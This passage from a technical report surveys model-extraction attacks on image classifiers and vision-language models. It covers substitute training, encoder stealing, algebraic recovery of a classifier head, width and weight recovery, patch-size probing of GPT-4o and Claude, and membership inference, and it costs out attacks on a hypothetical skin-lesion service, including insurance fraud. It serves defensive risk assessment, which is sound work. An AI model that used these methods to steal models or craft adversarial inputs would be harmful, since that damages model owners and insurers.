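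By the time of the attack, there was a public collection of 64 gallbladder ultrasound videos with 15,800 frames. The attacker in the experiment got only hard labels and had a budget of 5,000 queries. The attack had two steps:

1. Send 5,000 frames to the target and train a first substitute on the answers.
2. Train a second substitute on those frames and on the 10,800 that the attacker never sent. For the unsent frames, the first substitute and a running average of the second supply provisional soft labels. Training ignores frames on which the first substitute is unsure.

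The second step needs no further queries. With the best network design, it raised the copy's accuracy from 71.31% to 77.05%, compared with 90.16% for the target. The copy gave the same answer as the target on 77.05% of the test images.

Raj and colleagues emphasise that the copy beat two radiologists, who scored 70.00% and 68.30%. The copy found 90% of the cancers, compared with 70.7% and 73.2% for the radiologists, but it raised more false alarms. It correctly cleared 76% of the images without cancer, while the radiologists cleared 87.3% and 81.1%. The reported percentages imply a test set of 122 images, so the copy's accuracy has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way.

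The attack was much less successful on a second target, a model that distinguishes COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs in ultrasound images with 89.91% accuracy. After 5,000 queries, the copies reached only 64% to 66%, and always answering "healthy" would score about 53% on the dataset the target came from. The second training step made the copy slightly less accurate. Results varied just as widely on ordinary photographs. In the supplement to *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, the best copies after 5,000 queries have 74.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 20.21% on 200 bird species.

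The gallbladder attack used about four times as many images as the owner did. If the public frames were free, copying was cheaper than building as long as each query cost less than a quarter of what the owner paid per labelled image. At $10 per labelled image, the limit would be about $2.50 per query, so query prices would hardly deter anyone. However, the copy was 13 points less accurate than the target.

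The public videos also came with labels, malignant or non-malignant, which Raj and colleagues deliberately ignored but a real thief would use. The experiment shows that an outsider can partly copy a medical classifier. But because it included no comparison model trained on those labels, it doesn't show how much expert work the target's outputs replaced.

### Costing an attack on the lesion classifier

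To apply the inequality to the lesion classifier, suppose the company paid $4 for each photograph and $6 for a dermatologist to diagnose it. Its 1,600 images then cost $16,000. Suppose also that the service charges $0.10 per query. The query counts below come from attacks on other models, so they are only rough guides.

| Attacker | Queries | Cost of each image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic using its own photographs | 10,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
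| Outsider who buys lesion photographs | 10,000 | $4 | $41,000 |
| Outsider using unrelated public photographs | 60,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Outsider using a data-free attack | 20 million | $0 | $2 million |

The clinic pays a sixteenth of what the company paid. The outsider who buys lesion photographs would save money only if about 3,900 were enough, and would still need an account first. Unrelated photographs are cheap but would probably give a poor copy, as they did for the eye-disease classifier that Orekondy and colleagues attacked, even though it returned full scores. Specialising in skin lesions therefore deters strangers, mainly by making suitable images expensive, but does not deter users who photograph lesions every day. A public collection of lesion photographs would remove much of the protection against strangers.

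A clinic may still have little reason to steal the model, because it already has a diagnosis from a doctor or laboratory for many of its photographs. If those diagnoses train a classifier as well as the target model's outputs do, the clinic could build a model from its own records. The outputs are more useful to a customer with many photographs and few diagnoses, such as a service that stores images for patients. When deciding whom to admit, the company should therefore ask which applicants hold many unlabelled lesion photographs.

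The small scale of the project also limits what a thief can save. The company spent $16,000 on data and started from a public backbone, while the model that Jagielski and colleagues attacked was trained on a billion private images, which few attackers could collect at any price. A narrow model is a less attractive target if its training set is small and cheap, but a small set can still be expensive. If each diagnosis required a biopsy and cost $500, the company's data would have cost more than $800,000, and even the outsider who bought 10,000 photographs would save a great deal by copying the model.

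These comparisons don't apply to an attacker who wants to study the model's mistakes. A clinic that plans to alter photographs so that an insurer's algorithm reports cancer has to copy that algorithm, because a classifier built from the clinic's own records might make different errors. The clinic would have to weigh the cost of copying against the payments it hopes to collect. Papernot and colleagues needed about 6,400 queries to make a rough copy of a digit classifier that was good enough to produce adversarial images. At $0.10 each, that many queries would cost $640, which a few false claims could easily cover.

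## Comparing general-purpose encoders with customised classifiers

The lesion classifier returns 8 probabilities for each photograph, but the backbone inside it produces 768 features. Some companies sell access to just a backbone. Their customers upload images, receive the features and train their own heads on them. Researchers call such a network an encoder. They call the list of features it returns for one image a feature vector.

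A customised classifier returns a shorter output for each query than a general-purpose encoder does, which should hinder an attacker. But its developer usually starts from a public backbone, which the attacker can download too. The classifier may therefore not be safer than the encoder, even if narrowing a model makes it harder to copy.

### Copying an encoder from its features

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, copied encoders by querying the target once per image and training a substitute to reproduce the features. If $t(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the feature vectors from target and substitute, and $D$ is the attacker's set of images, the loss is

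$$L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\lVert t(x)-s(x)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert t(x)-s(A(x))\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here $A(x)$ is a randomly altered version of the image, perhaps flipped, recoloured or converted to greyscale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the altered versions.

Many encoders are trained with contrastive learning, which pulls together the feature vectors of two altered versions of the same picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. A target trained this way would return nearly the same features for an altered picture $A(x)$ as for the original $x$, so the attacker can reuse the stored features of $x$ instead of sending extra queries.

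Liu and colleagues tested this on an encoder they had pretrained on CIFAR-10. They judged each copy by training a classifier on top of it to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign. With 2,500 queries, the copy reached 79.17% accuracy, against 80.67% for the original. Querying the altered versions of the images as well took 252,500 queries and gave 79.11%, while leaving those versions out gave 51.50%. However, a network they pretrained on the same 2,500 images without any queries reached 71.40%, so the original encoder's outputs added less than eight percentage points.

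They also attacked a commercial encoder from Clarifai, which charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries. For $16 they got a copy, and heads trained on it to recognise digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs reached 95% to 102% of the accuracy of heads trained on the original. Training and testing the original's heads through Clarifai's service had cost them $931.60, so even an ordinary customer could save money by copying the encoder first.

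Their largest target was CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on 400 million captioned images using 255,744 GPU-hours. CLIP is public, so it served only as a test case. Copying it took 113,000 queries and 54 hours on one GPU. The copy's accuracy was 93% to 101% of CLIP's on the same four tasks.

These percentages compare accuracies, not fidelity, and they depend on how the tester builds the heads. In *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran StolenEncoder with 2,500 queries against their own CIFAR-10 encoder. The copy kept 64% of the target's accuracy on traffic signs, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 98%. Wu and colleagues used a smaller substitute and single-layer heads. Liu and colleagues used heads with two hidden layers, which may have made up for some of the copy's defects.

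### Using other images as landmarks

StolenEncoder matches feature vectors one image at a time. Sha, He and colleagues (2023), in *Can't Steal?*, proposed an attack called Cont-Steal that also compares each image with the others in a batch of $N$. The attacker makes two altered versions of every image, sends one to the target and gives the other to the substitute. If $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the resulting feature vectors for image $i$, the loss for that image is

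$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(s_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\,\text{sim}(s_i,t_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{\,\text{sim}(s_i,s_k)/\tau}}$$

The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when $s_i$ moves towards $t_i$ and away from the feature vectors of all the other images, so each output from the target helps to position the vectors for every image in the batch.

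Cont-Steal can greatly outperform one-at-a-time matching when the attacker's images come from a different dataset than the target's training images. In one experiment, the attacker queried an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 with images from STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs. Fidelity on CIFAR-10 was 84.1% with Cont-Steal and 47.9% with one-at-a-time matching.

Cont-Steal makes new altered versions of its images in every round of training, so it has to keep querying the target. Wu and colleagues count 250,000 queries for 2,500 images over 100 rounds. Sha and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost $10 at $1 per 1,000, which covers only 10,000 queries, so they probably counted each image once.

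Wu and colleagues reduced the number of queries by making them all before training. Their attack crops and alters each image in ten ways, averages the target's ten feature vectors, and trains the substitute to match the average. With 25,000 queries, the substitute kept 83% of the target's accuracy on a task with 100 classes. Cont-Steal kept 74% with ten times as many queries. Against CLIP, the attack used 60,000 images, and the substitute kept between 81% and 97% of CLIP's accuracy, depending on the task.

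A copy of CLIP may also inherit its ability to classify images without a trained head, which ordinary encoders lack. CLIP includes a second network that turns text into feature vectors, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". An attacker who reproduces the image features can combine them with the public text network. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) demonstrated this on models that pair text with graphs, which are networks of linked items. Its argument also applies to CLIP-type models, although it didn't test them.

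Some encoder services distort their feature vectors to make copying harder, and newer attacks target these services. *BESA* (2025) is designed to recover the undistorted features, and *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports critical weaknesses in a defence called B4B.

### Stealing the features or only the labels

Sha and colleagues also compared the two kinds of target directly. They took an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, added a head for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and attacked the result twice, once when the service returned feature vectors and once when it returned only hard labels. They matched the feature vectors one at a time, so Cont-Steal's advantage did not affect the comparison.

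With CIFAR-10 images as queries, fidelity was 78.5% using features and 71.2% using labels. With photographs of house numbers, it was 50.7% using features and 19.2% using labels, compared with about 10% for guessing. A feature vector describes the picture even if the picture doesn't suit the task, whereas a label such as "frog" for a house number reveals very little.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. After copying the encoder, Sha and colleagues trained a new head on labelled images for the final task, whereas the copy of the classifier got all its labels from the target. Someone who copied an encoder to diagnose skin lesions would still need photographs labelled with diagnoses.

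### Seven backbones under the same attack

So far the evidence favours the customised classifier. Raj and Varma studied attacks in which the classifier's backbone is public and the attacker also has a strong public backbone. They built seven targets for each of three tasks: CIFAR-10 (ten classes), Indoor-67 (67 kinds of indoor scene) and Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object). In each set of seven, four targets used ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, and three used vision transformers (sizes S, B and L) pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million pictures. In the first set of experiments they trained only the heads, as the lesion company did.

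The attacker sent 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and received hard labels. Raj and Varma tried four substitutes: ResNet-34, ViT-B, ViT-L, and a ViT-B from a CLIP-type model. The table gives the fidelity of the ViT-L substitute, with the target's accuracy in brackets.

| Target's backbone | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.20% (80.74%) | 40.22% (54.70%) | 46.23% (67.75%) |
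| ResNet-34 | 77.85% (81.96%) | 39.63% (58.06%) | 52.39% (74.36%) |
| ResNet-50 | 71.56% (80.24%) | 44.70% (45.97%) | 44.80% (58.47%) |
| ResNet-101 | 75.39% (84.64%) | 36.72% (51.49%) | 56.75% (74.78%) |
| ViT-S | 82.31% (86.38%) | 49.70% (78.51%) | 54.22% (84.78%) |
| ViT-B | 91.10% (94.12%) | 46.79% (82.76%) | 54.72% (87.67%) |
| ViT-L | 94.28% (97.61%) | 60.52% (87.39%) | 62.94% (94.13%) |

The ViT-L target was the easiest to copy on every task, by 17 to 21 points over ResNet-18. Raj and Varma argue that a strong backbone largely separates the classes before the head is trained. In their plots, the larger transformers' features for CIFAR-10 images formed well-separated clusters, even though the models had not been trained on CIFAR-10. On this view, the head only has to assign labels to the clusters, and an attacker with an equally good backbone can learn to do the same from a few thousand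 labels, so the owner and the attacker both benefit from the same public pretraining.

### How much is due to accuracy

The ResNet-18 targets were also 17 to 33 points less accurate than the ViT-L targets. Since a target's accuracy tends to limit the fidelity of its copies, some of the gap in fidelity would appear even if owner and attacker shared nothing. Dividing each fidelity by the target's accuracy roughly adjusts for this. On CIFAR-10 the result is 0.91 for ResNet-18 and 0.97 for ViT-L. On Indoor-67 it is 0.74 and 0.69, and on Caltech-256 it is 0.68 and 0.67, so ViT-L no longer looks easier to copy on the two harder tasks. The adjustment is only approximate because some of the matching answers are mistakes that both models make.

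The results also differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, ViT-S was less than two points more accurate than ResNet-101, but its copy was seven points more faithful. On Caltech-256, ViT-S and ViT-B were both at least ten points more accurate than ResNet-101, but their copies were slightly less faithful.

In a second set of experiments, Raj and Varma fine-tuned all layers of six of the targets, leaving out ViT-L, and repeated the attack. Fine-tuning removed much of the difference in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, all six targets were between 96.5% and 98.4% accurate, and the gap in fidelity between ResNet-18 (90.89%) and ViT-B (91.06%) nearly vanished. Fidelity exceeded 93% for the three other ResNets. On Caltech-256, ResNet-101 was easier to copy than ViT-B, with a fidelity of 61.67% against 56.98%. Both transformers had higher fidelity than every ResNet only on Indoor-67, where they were also more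 accurate, but Raj and Varma conclude that transformers were again easier to copy.

Fine-tuning the whole backbone moves it away from the public version, but in these experiments it didn't generally make the model harder to copy. Across the six backbones and three tasks, full fine-tuning raised the fidelity of the copy in 16 of 18 cases. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, fidelity rose from 71.56% to 93.80%. The fine-tuned targets were more accurate, which probably explains most of the increase.

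### Changing only the attacker's backbone

Keeping the target fixed and changing the substitute is a better test of shared pretraining. In their supplement, Raj and Varma gave the attacker the target's own backbone. Against the ViT-S targets, a ViT-S substitute achieved fidelities of 84.63%, 58.73% and 61.23% on the three tasks, two to nine points higher than the ViT-L substitute, which has 14 times as many weights. But against the ResNet-18 target on Caltech-256, a ResNet-18 substitute reached only 25.27%, compared with 46.23% for ViT-L. A matching backbone evidently helps most when its features already suit the task.

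Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, with 50,000 ImageNet queries and hard labels. Each target had a small trained network on top of the same public ResNet-50, whose weights were frozen. The figures measure fidelity.

| Substitute | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 101 kinds of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ResNet-50 as the target | 92.80% | 28.48% | 54.71% |
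| Wrong backbone (CLIP's ViT-L) | 69.12% | 7.00% | 20.48% |
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 15.82% | 11.89% | 3.65% |

CLIP's transformer is much larger than the ResNet-50 and had far more pretraining, so the gap of 21 to 34 points between the top two rows comes from matching the target's backbone, not from using a stronger network. This is the clearest evidence for the shared-pretraining argument, although it covers only one target backbone. Even with the matching backbone, the attacker copied the classifier poorly when the query images had little to do with the task, as the house-number column shows.

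Shared pretraining may also help an attacker reproduce a target model's mistakes. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a pretrained ResNet-34 substitute repeated 51.4% of the errors of a pretrained ResNet-34 target, but only 21.1% of the errors of a target trained from scratch. They suspect that the similar training is responsible. However, the pretrained target made fewer than half as many errors, and these may have been mainly on images that every network tends to misclassify. If the similar training is the cause, a public backbone is especially concerning when the attacker wants to study a model's errors, as a clinic planning insurance fraud would.

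### An attack that treats fine-tuned models as hard targets

*Siamese*, an attack presented in December 2025, appears to start from the opposite view, that vision models fine-tuned from a large public network are a significant challenge for traditional extraction attacks. Its attacker has no images and receives only hard labels. The substitute is also a large public network, which the attacker adapts with several soft prompts, short lists of trainable numbers that enter the network along with the image. Training keeps the prompts different from one another, so that they interfere less, and combines what they learn. The attack was over 10% more accurate than the best earlier ones.

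The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different attackers. Traditional attacks mostly targeted models trained from scratch, and many also used substitutes trained that way. Raj and Varma gave their attacker real photographs and a strong pretrained substitute. With a weaker substitute, they also found that a fine-tuned transformer resisted extraction. On Indoor-67, a ResNet-34 substitute matched the ViT-B target on only 25.44% of images, compared with 46.79% for a ViT-L substitute. *Siamese* overcomes this difficulty by giving the attacker a large pretrained network too, and concludes that fine-tuned models are highly vulnerable.

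It is unclear whether a model with a strong public backbone is easier to copy than an equally accurate model without one. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an earlier study by Atli and colleagues in which pretrained substitutes copied pretrained targets better than they copied targets trained from scratch, which is consistent with Raj and Varma's first experiments. But showing that a new attack beats older attacks on the same targets can't answer the question, and Raj and Varma's results on fully fine-tuned targets suggest that the difference is small when accuracy is similar.

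### The protection that short answers give

A hard label from the lesion classifier would carry at most 3 bits of information, because there are 8 classes, so 5,000 labels would carry less than 2 kilobytes. The same number of queries to an encoder with 768 features would return 3.84 million numbers.

The effect of hiding class scores depends on the attacker's images, even when the attacker has the right backbone. Fu and colleagues ran their attack with hard labels and again with the scores for all classes. Hiding the scores reduced fidelity from 98.16% to 92.80% on CIFAR-10, from 76.35% to 54.71% on food, and from 62.02% to 28.48% on house numbers. ImageNet has few images that resemble house numbers or skin lesions, so returning only the diagnosis would probably hinder an outsider with no lesion photographs considerably.

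Hiding the class names is a weaker measure. A service could return "class 5" instead of "melanoma", so that attackers couldn't use the names to generate suitable images. But *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two public pretrained models to infer from the target's outputs what kind of images it is meant to classify, and improved the prompts for an image generator step by step. With the same number of queries, it outperformed attacks that had the class names.

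Returning only short answers matters most when the backbone is private. The lesion company uses an unchanged public backbone, so anyone who knows which one it is can compute the features themselves. If a company had instead pretrained its own encoder on millions of private scans, returning feature vectors would expose the most expensive part of its system to attacks like StolenEncoder. A thief could then use the copied encoder for many tasks besides the original one.

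### The advantage that a public backbone gives an attacker

An attacker who uses the lesion company's backbone needs to copy only the head. The company cannot rely on keeping its choice of backbone secret, since Fu and colleagues identified the backbone in 16 of the 18 services they tested.

Raj and Varma suggest that developers may have to choose between accuracy and protection from theft. A weaker backbone would be a poor choice for the lesion company because it would make diagnoses less reliable and wouldn't stop a thief who only wants an accurate copy. On CIFAR-10, ViT-L substitutes were more accurate than three of the four ResNet targets they copied.

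A private backbone would take away the attacker's head start, and the results with the wrong backbone suggest that the effect could be large. But the company has too few photographs to pretrain one, so it would have to buy or license a backbone that isn't public. That backbone would help only while no other service let attackers query it for its features.

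## Checking whether weights or architecture can be recovered

Training a substitute produces an approximate copy, but for some models an attacker can calculate the weights instead. The lesion classifier is the easiest case, because an attacker who has identified its public, frozen backbone can compute the features and only has to recover the head.

### Solving for the head

Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the denominator that all classes share. Taking the logarithm then leaves

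$$\ln\frac{p_k}{p_1} = (w_k - w_1)\cdot z + (b_k - b_1)$$

The service's answer provides the left side, and the public backbone provides the features $z$. For the photograph with 0.71 for melanoma and 0.19 for an ordinary mole, the left side is $\ln(0.71/0.19)$, or about 1.32. The result is a linear equation whose unknowns are the $d$ entries of $w_k - w_1$ and the constant $b_k - b_1$. Tramèr and colleagues solved equations like this to copy a logistic regression.

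Solving the equations again takes $d+1$ queries, here 769, if the equations are independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Each answer supplies one equation for each of the seven non-reference classes, so the same 769 queries are enough for the whole head.

The solution may differ from the company's own head by a shift common to all classes. Adding the same vector to every $w_k$ and the same constant to every $b_k$ changes all 8 scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attacker's copy is therefore functionally equivalent to the target.

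At the assumed price of $0.10 per query, the attack costs $76.90, and a clinic that uploads 50 photographs a day would finish it in 16 days. The attacker needs to know the features but doesn't have to choose them, so an outsider without lesion photographs could use varied photographs of buses and furniture instead.

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on text classifiers built on BERT, a public language network that also produces 768 features. The attack used up to 1,536 queries and a least-squares fit, because small numerical errors can make the minimum set of equations unstable. When the developer had frozen BERT, the copies had 100% fidelity. The core of the attack took 20 lines of code. The algebra doesn't depend on text, so it also applies to images.

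### What makes the solution inexact

If the service rounds to two decimals, a reported probability of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so its logarithm is uncertain by about half a unit. A probability reported as 0.00 has no logarithm. Extra queries reduce the error. The attacker can also train a head on the rounded answers, and rounding barely hurt the copies that Orekondy and colleagues trained.

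Hard labels make recovery harder because they give the attacker inequalities instead of equations. A "melanoma" label only means that melanoma's score was the highest. The attacker can recover some equations by blending one image into another until the label changes, since the two top scores are equal at that point. But finding each point takes many queries, and ordinary image files store only 256 levels per colour channel, which limits how precisely the attacker can locate it.

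Fine-tuning the backbone also prevents an exact solution, because the public version no longer produces the target's features. On a two-class task, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used 1,821 queries for the calculation, and fidelity was about 10 points lower than for a substitute trained on 67,349. On a three-class task, the calculation worked poorly. They then trained a substitute first and used its features to solve for a new head with the same queries, which improved fidelity by up to 4 points over training alone. Although fine-tuning prevents an exact solution, it usually made trained copies more faithful in Raj and Varma's experiments.

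Unknown preprocessing causes a similar problem. A service may crop or resize a photograph before passing it to the backbone, and an attacker who does this differently computes the features of a slightly different picture. The attacker can detect the mistake by making more queries than there are unknowns. With 1,000 queries and 769 unknowns per class, only the correct preprocessing fits all the equations almost perfectly. An attacker can keep trying common settings until the equations fit, and can test guesses about the backbone in the same way.

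The lesion company can run the attack itself in an afternoon. It should solve for the head using answers in the exact format customers receive, then compare the result with the real model on new photographs. If the two agree on almost all of them, a test based on trained substitutes will greatly overstate how many queries an attacker needs.

### What the number of classes gives away

An attacker who doesn't know the backbone may still be able to find its width, the number of features $d$. Suppose the attacker collects the raw scores for $n$ images and makes each image's scores a column of a matrix $S$. Leaving out the constants $b_k$,

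$$S = WZ, \qquad \text{rank}(S) \le \min(d, K)$$

where $W$ holds the head's weights, $Z$ holds the unknown features and $K$ is the number of classes. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the scores vary. If $K$ is larger than $d$, the rank normally stops growing at $d$, however many images the attacker sends. The constants, and the use of log-probabilities in place of raw scores, can add one or two to the count. Since real scores contain small errors, the attacker computes the matrix's singular values, which measure the variation in each direction, and looks for a sharp drop.

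Language models are vulnerable because they score tens of thousands of possible next tokens but have only a few thousand features, a number called the model's width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For less than $20, they also recovered the final layer of both, up to an unknown mixing of the features. Finding the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200. The services returned only the top few scores, but they let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the rest. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers told them about the attack.

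An attacker can't recover the width of an 8-class model this way, because its scores vary in at most 8 directions whether the backbone has 768 features or 2,048. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an attacker could recover the 768 features of ViT-B but not the 1,024 of ViT-L. If an encoder returns its features, a single output is enough to show its width. Narrowing the task does prevent this attack, but that helps the lesion company little because the width of a public backbone is already known.

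Adding noise to the scores hides a model's weights better than its width. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), the attack still recovered the exact width of a toy model with 64 features when the noise was as large as the scores, while the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. The paper also examines why the attack stops at the last layer. In another toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an earlier matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them.

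### Recovering a whole ReLU network

Some attacks recover every layer, but only of networks made of ReLU units. If an attacker moves in a straight line from one input to another, the output of such a network changes in straight segments. It bends wherever a unit switches on or off, which researchers call a critical point. In a network $f$ with one hidden layer, the slopes on the two sides of a critical point differ by

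$$\nabla f(x_{\text{one side}}) - \nabla f(x_{\text{other side}}) = \pm\, a_j w_j$$

where $w_j$ holds the weights going into unit $j$ and $a_j$ is the weight coming out. The attacker estimates the slopes by changing the input numbers slightly, one at a time. This gives $w_j$ up to a scale factor. A positive factor doesn't affect the network's answers, but the attacker must still find the sign, which determines on which side the unit is active. After recovering all the units in a layer, the attacker can compute that layer's output and start on the next.

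In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered a network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, with a worst-case output error of about 0.00000003. The table compares some of their results with those of later attacks that also used only queries.

| Attack | Answers | Inputs | Hidden layers | Queries (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
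| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw score | 784 | 1 layer of 32 units | 600,000 |
| Same | Raw score | 784 | 1 layer of 128 | 3 million |
| Same | Raw score | 80 | 2 layers, of 40 and 20 | 370,000 |
| Same | Raw score | 40 | 3 layers, of 20, 10 and 10 | 230,000 |
| *Navigating the Deep*, 2025 | Raw scores | 3,072 | 8 layers of 8 | 930 million |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Hard label | 784 | 4 layers of 16 | 5 billion |
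| Same | Hard label | 784 | 6 layers of 16 | 106 billion |

Finding the signs was the first bottleneck, because the 2020 attack generally had to try every combination, or $2^{256}$ possibilities for a layer of 256 units. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the search with a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. Their method found all the signs in a network with eight layers of 256 units and 1.2 million weights in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. However, they assumed the attacker already knew the weights apart from their signs.

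That assumption hid a second bottleneck. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) showed in *Navigating the Deep* that the existing method for finding the weights stalled after the third layer, partly because it wrongly assigned units from deeper layers to the layer under attack. After correcting this, they extracted networks with eight layers of eight units. For the network in the table, the copy's outputs were within 0.04% of the target's on about 74% of the input space. With 16 units per layer, the full attack stopped at the seventh layer.

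When a model returns only hard labels, the attacker can't see where its output bends. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack for this case, on networks with at most four hidden units. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues then found a much faster method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). The boundary between two classes also consists of flat pieces and changes direction where a unit switches on or off, so an attacker can follow the boundary and look for bends. They applied this method to a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters, which was only 52% accurate. But their proof of concept assumed that the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly, and it used the target's own weights to compute slopes.

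Ito and colleagues removed these shortcuts in 2026 with a method that finds the signs without additional queries. Theirs was the first complete hard-label attack on trained networks of this kind to use only queries. They measured over 98% agreement, but on random noise, so the figure doesn't show how well the copies match on real pictures.

These attacks don't yet threaten full-size vision models. The attacker must know the architecture and be able to send arbitrary real numbers as input, and the target must calculate with high precision, typically 64 bits. *Navigating the Deep* used input values from −1,000 to 1,000, which no image file can supply. The attacks can't extract vision transformers such as ViT-B at all, because their activation function is smooth and has no bends to find. ResNets do use ReLU units, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that the mathematics extends to convolutional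 networks. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the existing polynomial-time attacks don't work on the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studied. It tried to extract those networks from simulated measurements of a device's power use instead. Price is another barrier, since extracting even the 128-unit network would cost about $300,000 at $0.10 per query.

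A company that deploys a small ReLU network should still test whether an attack can recover its weights. Comparing the recovered weights with the real ones is a stricter test than comparing outputs, since *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that matching outputs alone don't prove that an attack has recovered the parameters. The company also shouldn't assume that a special training method will protect the network, because *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that defeats one such method.

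### Finding the patch size with coloured squares

An attacker can learn some design settings of a large commercial model without recovering any weights. In *Steal the Patch Size*, presented in July 2026, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Most of these models cut images into square patches, as ViT-B does. The researchers showed each model pictures of a 6 × 6 grid of coloured squares and asked how many squares there were along a side.

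Repeating the test with squares of different widths reveals the patch size. Accuracy drops when the width is a multiple of the patch size, because each patch then falls inside a single square and contains no edges to help the model count. The drops came at multiples of 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5, and at multiples of 16 for GPT-4.1-mini.

GPT-4o showed no such pattern, which suggested that it resized every image to a fixed size. The researchers then placed the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas. If the canvas is $L$ pixels wide and the model shrinks or enlarges it to $S$ pixels, a patch of $P$ pixels corresponds to an interval of

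$$T = \frac{PL}{S}$$

in the original picture. A canvas of 448 pixels gave an interval of 14, so $S/P$ had to be 32. The formula then predicted intervals of 15, 16 and 17 for three larger canvases, and the results matched. To choose among the remaining possibilities, they resized test images to each candidate size in advance and checked which size changed GPT-4o's answers least. The clear winner was 512 pixels, which implies patches of 16.

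The method also gave patch sizes for two open Qwen models, where anyone can check them against the published settings. The values for GPT and Claude are inferences, though the successful predictions for GPT-4o make them fairly convincing. A full run took about 48,000 queries, but a smaller run with 200 images per width was enough to show the pattern and cost $10 to $50.

Hu and colleagues used the settings to make adversarial images on public models, simulating how the target would resize each picture. The share of images that made GPT-4o give a chosen wrong answer rose from 78.5% to 86.5%, so most of the success didn't depend on knowing the settings. The same images fooled Claude 3.7 only 4.5% of the time, down from 13.5%. When they simulated Claude's resizing instead, success against Claude rose from 13.5% to 18.5%.

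This attack has better evidence on full-size commercial vision systems than any other attack that infers architecture. It can fail if a service crops images or varies how it resizes them. It also needs a model that can count squares, which the lesion classifier can't do because it only returns diagnoses. But an attacker who identifies the classifier's public backbone can look up the patch size.

Hu and colleagues suggest randomising the preprocessing as a defence. This would also disturb the equations for the lesion classifier's head, because an attacker could no longer compute the exact features behind each answer. The company would have to check that the randomisation didn't make diagnoses less reliable.

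## Testing whether particular training images can be identified

Query limits do little to prevent membership inference, because an attacker needs only one query to test whether the developer trained on a particular photograph. A clinic that has already solved for the lesion classifier's head needs no queries, because it can compute the model's answer to any photograph itself.

### Overfitting as a clue

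Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training images. For one image, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.34 when $p$ is 0.71 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A model overfits when it learns details of individual training images as well as general patterns, so its loss is lower on those images than on new ones. The simplest attack therefore labels an image a "member" of the training set if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

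Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested an attack that treats low loss as a sign that an image was in the training set. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 25,000 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The attack classified 60% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, so the attack could rule out membership but could hardly ever confirm it.

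The attack fails because some images are easy to classify. A textbook photograph of a mole gets a probability near 1 whether or not the company trained the model on it.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose two attackers each test 1,000 photographs that the lesion company trained on and 1,000 that it didn't.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Overall accuracy | Flags that are right |
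|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| Attacker B | 50 | 1 | 52% | 98% |

Attacker A has the better accuracy, but its flags are only weak evidence that an image was in the training set. Attacker B identifies few training images but is almost always right when it flags one, which is far worse for those 50 patients.

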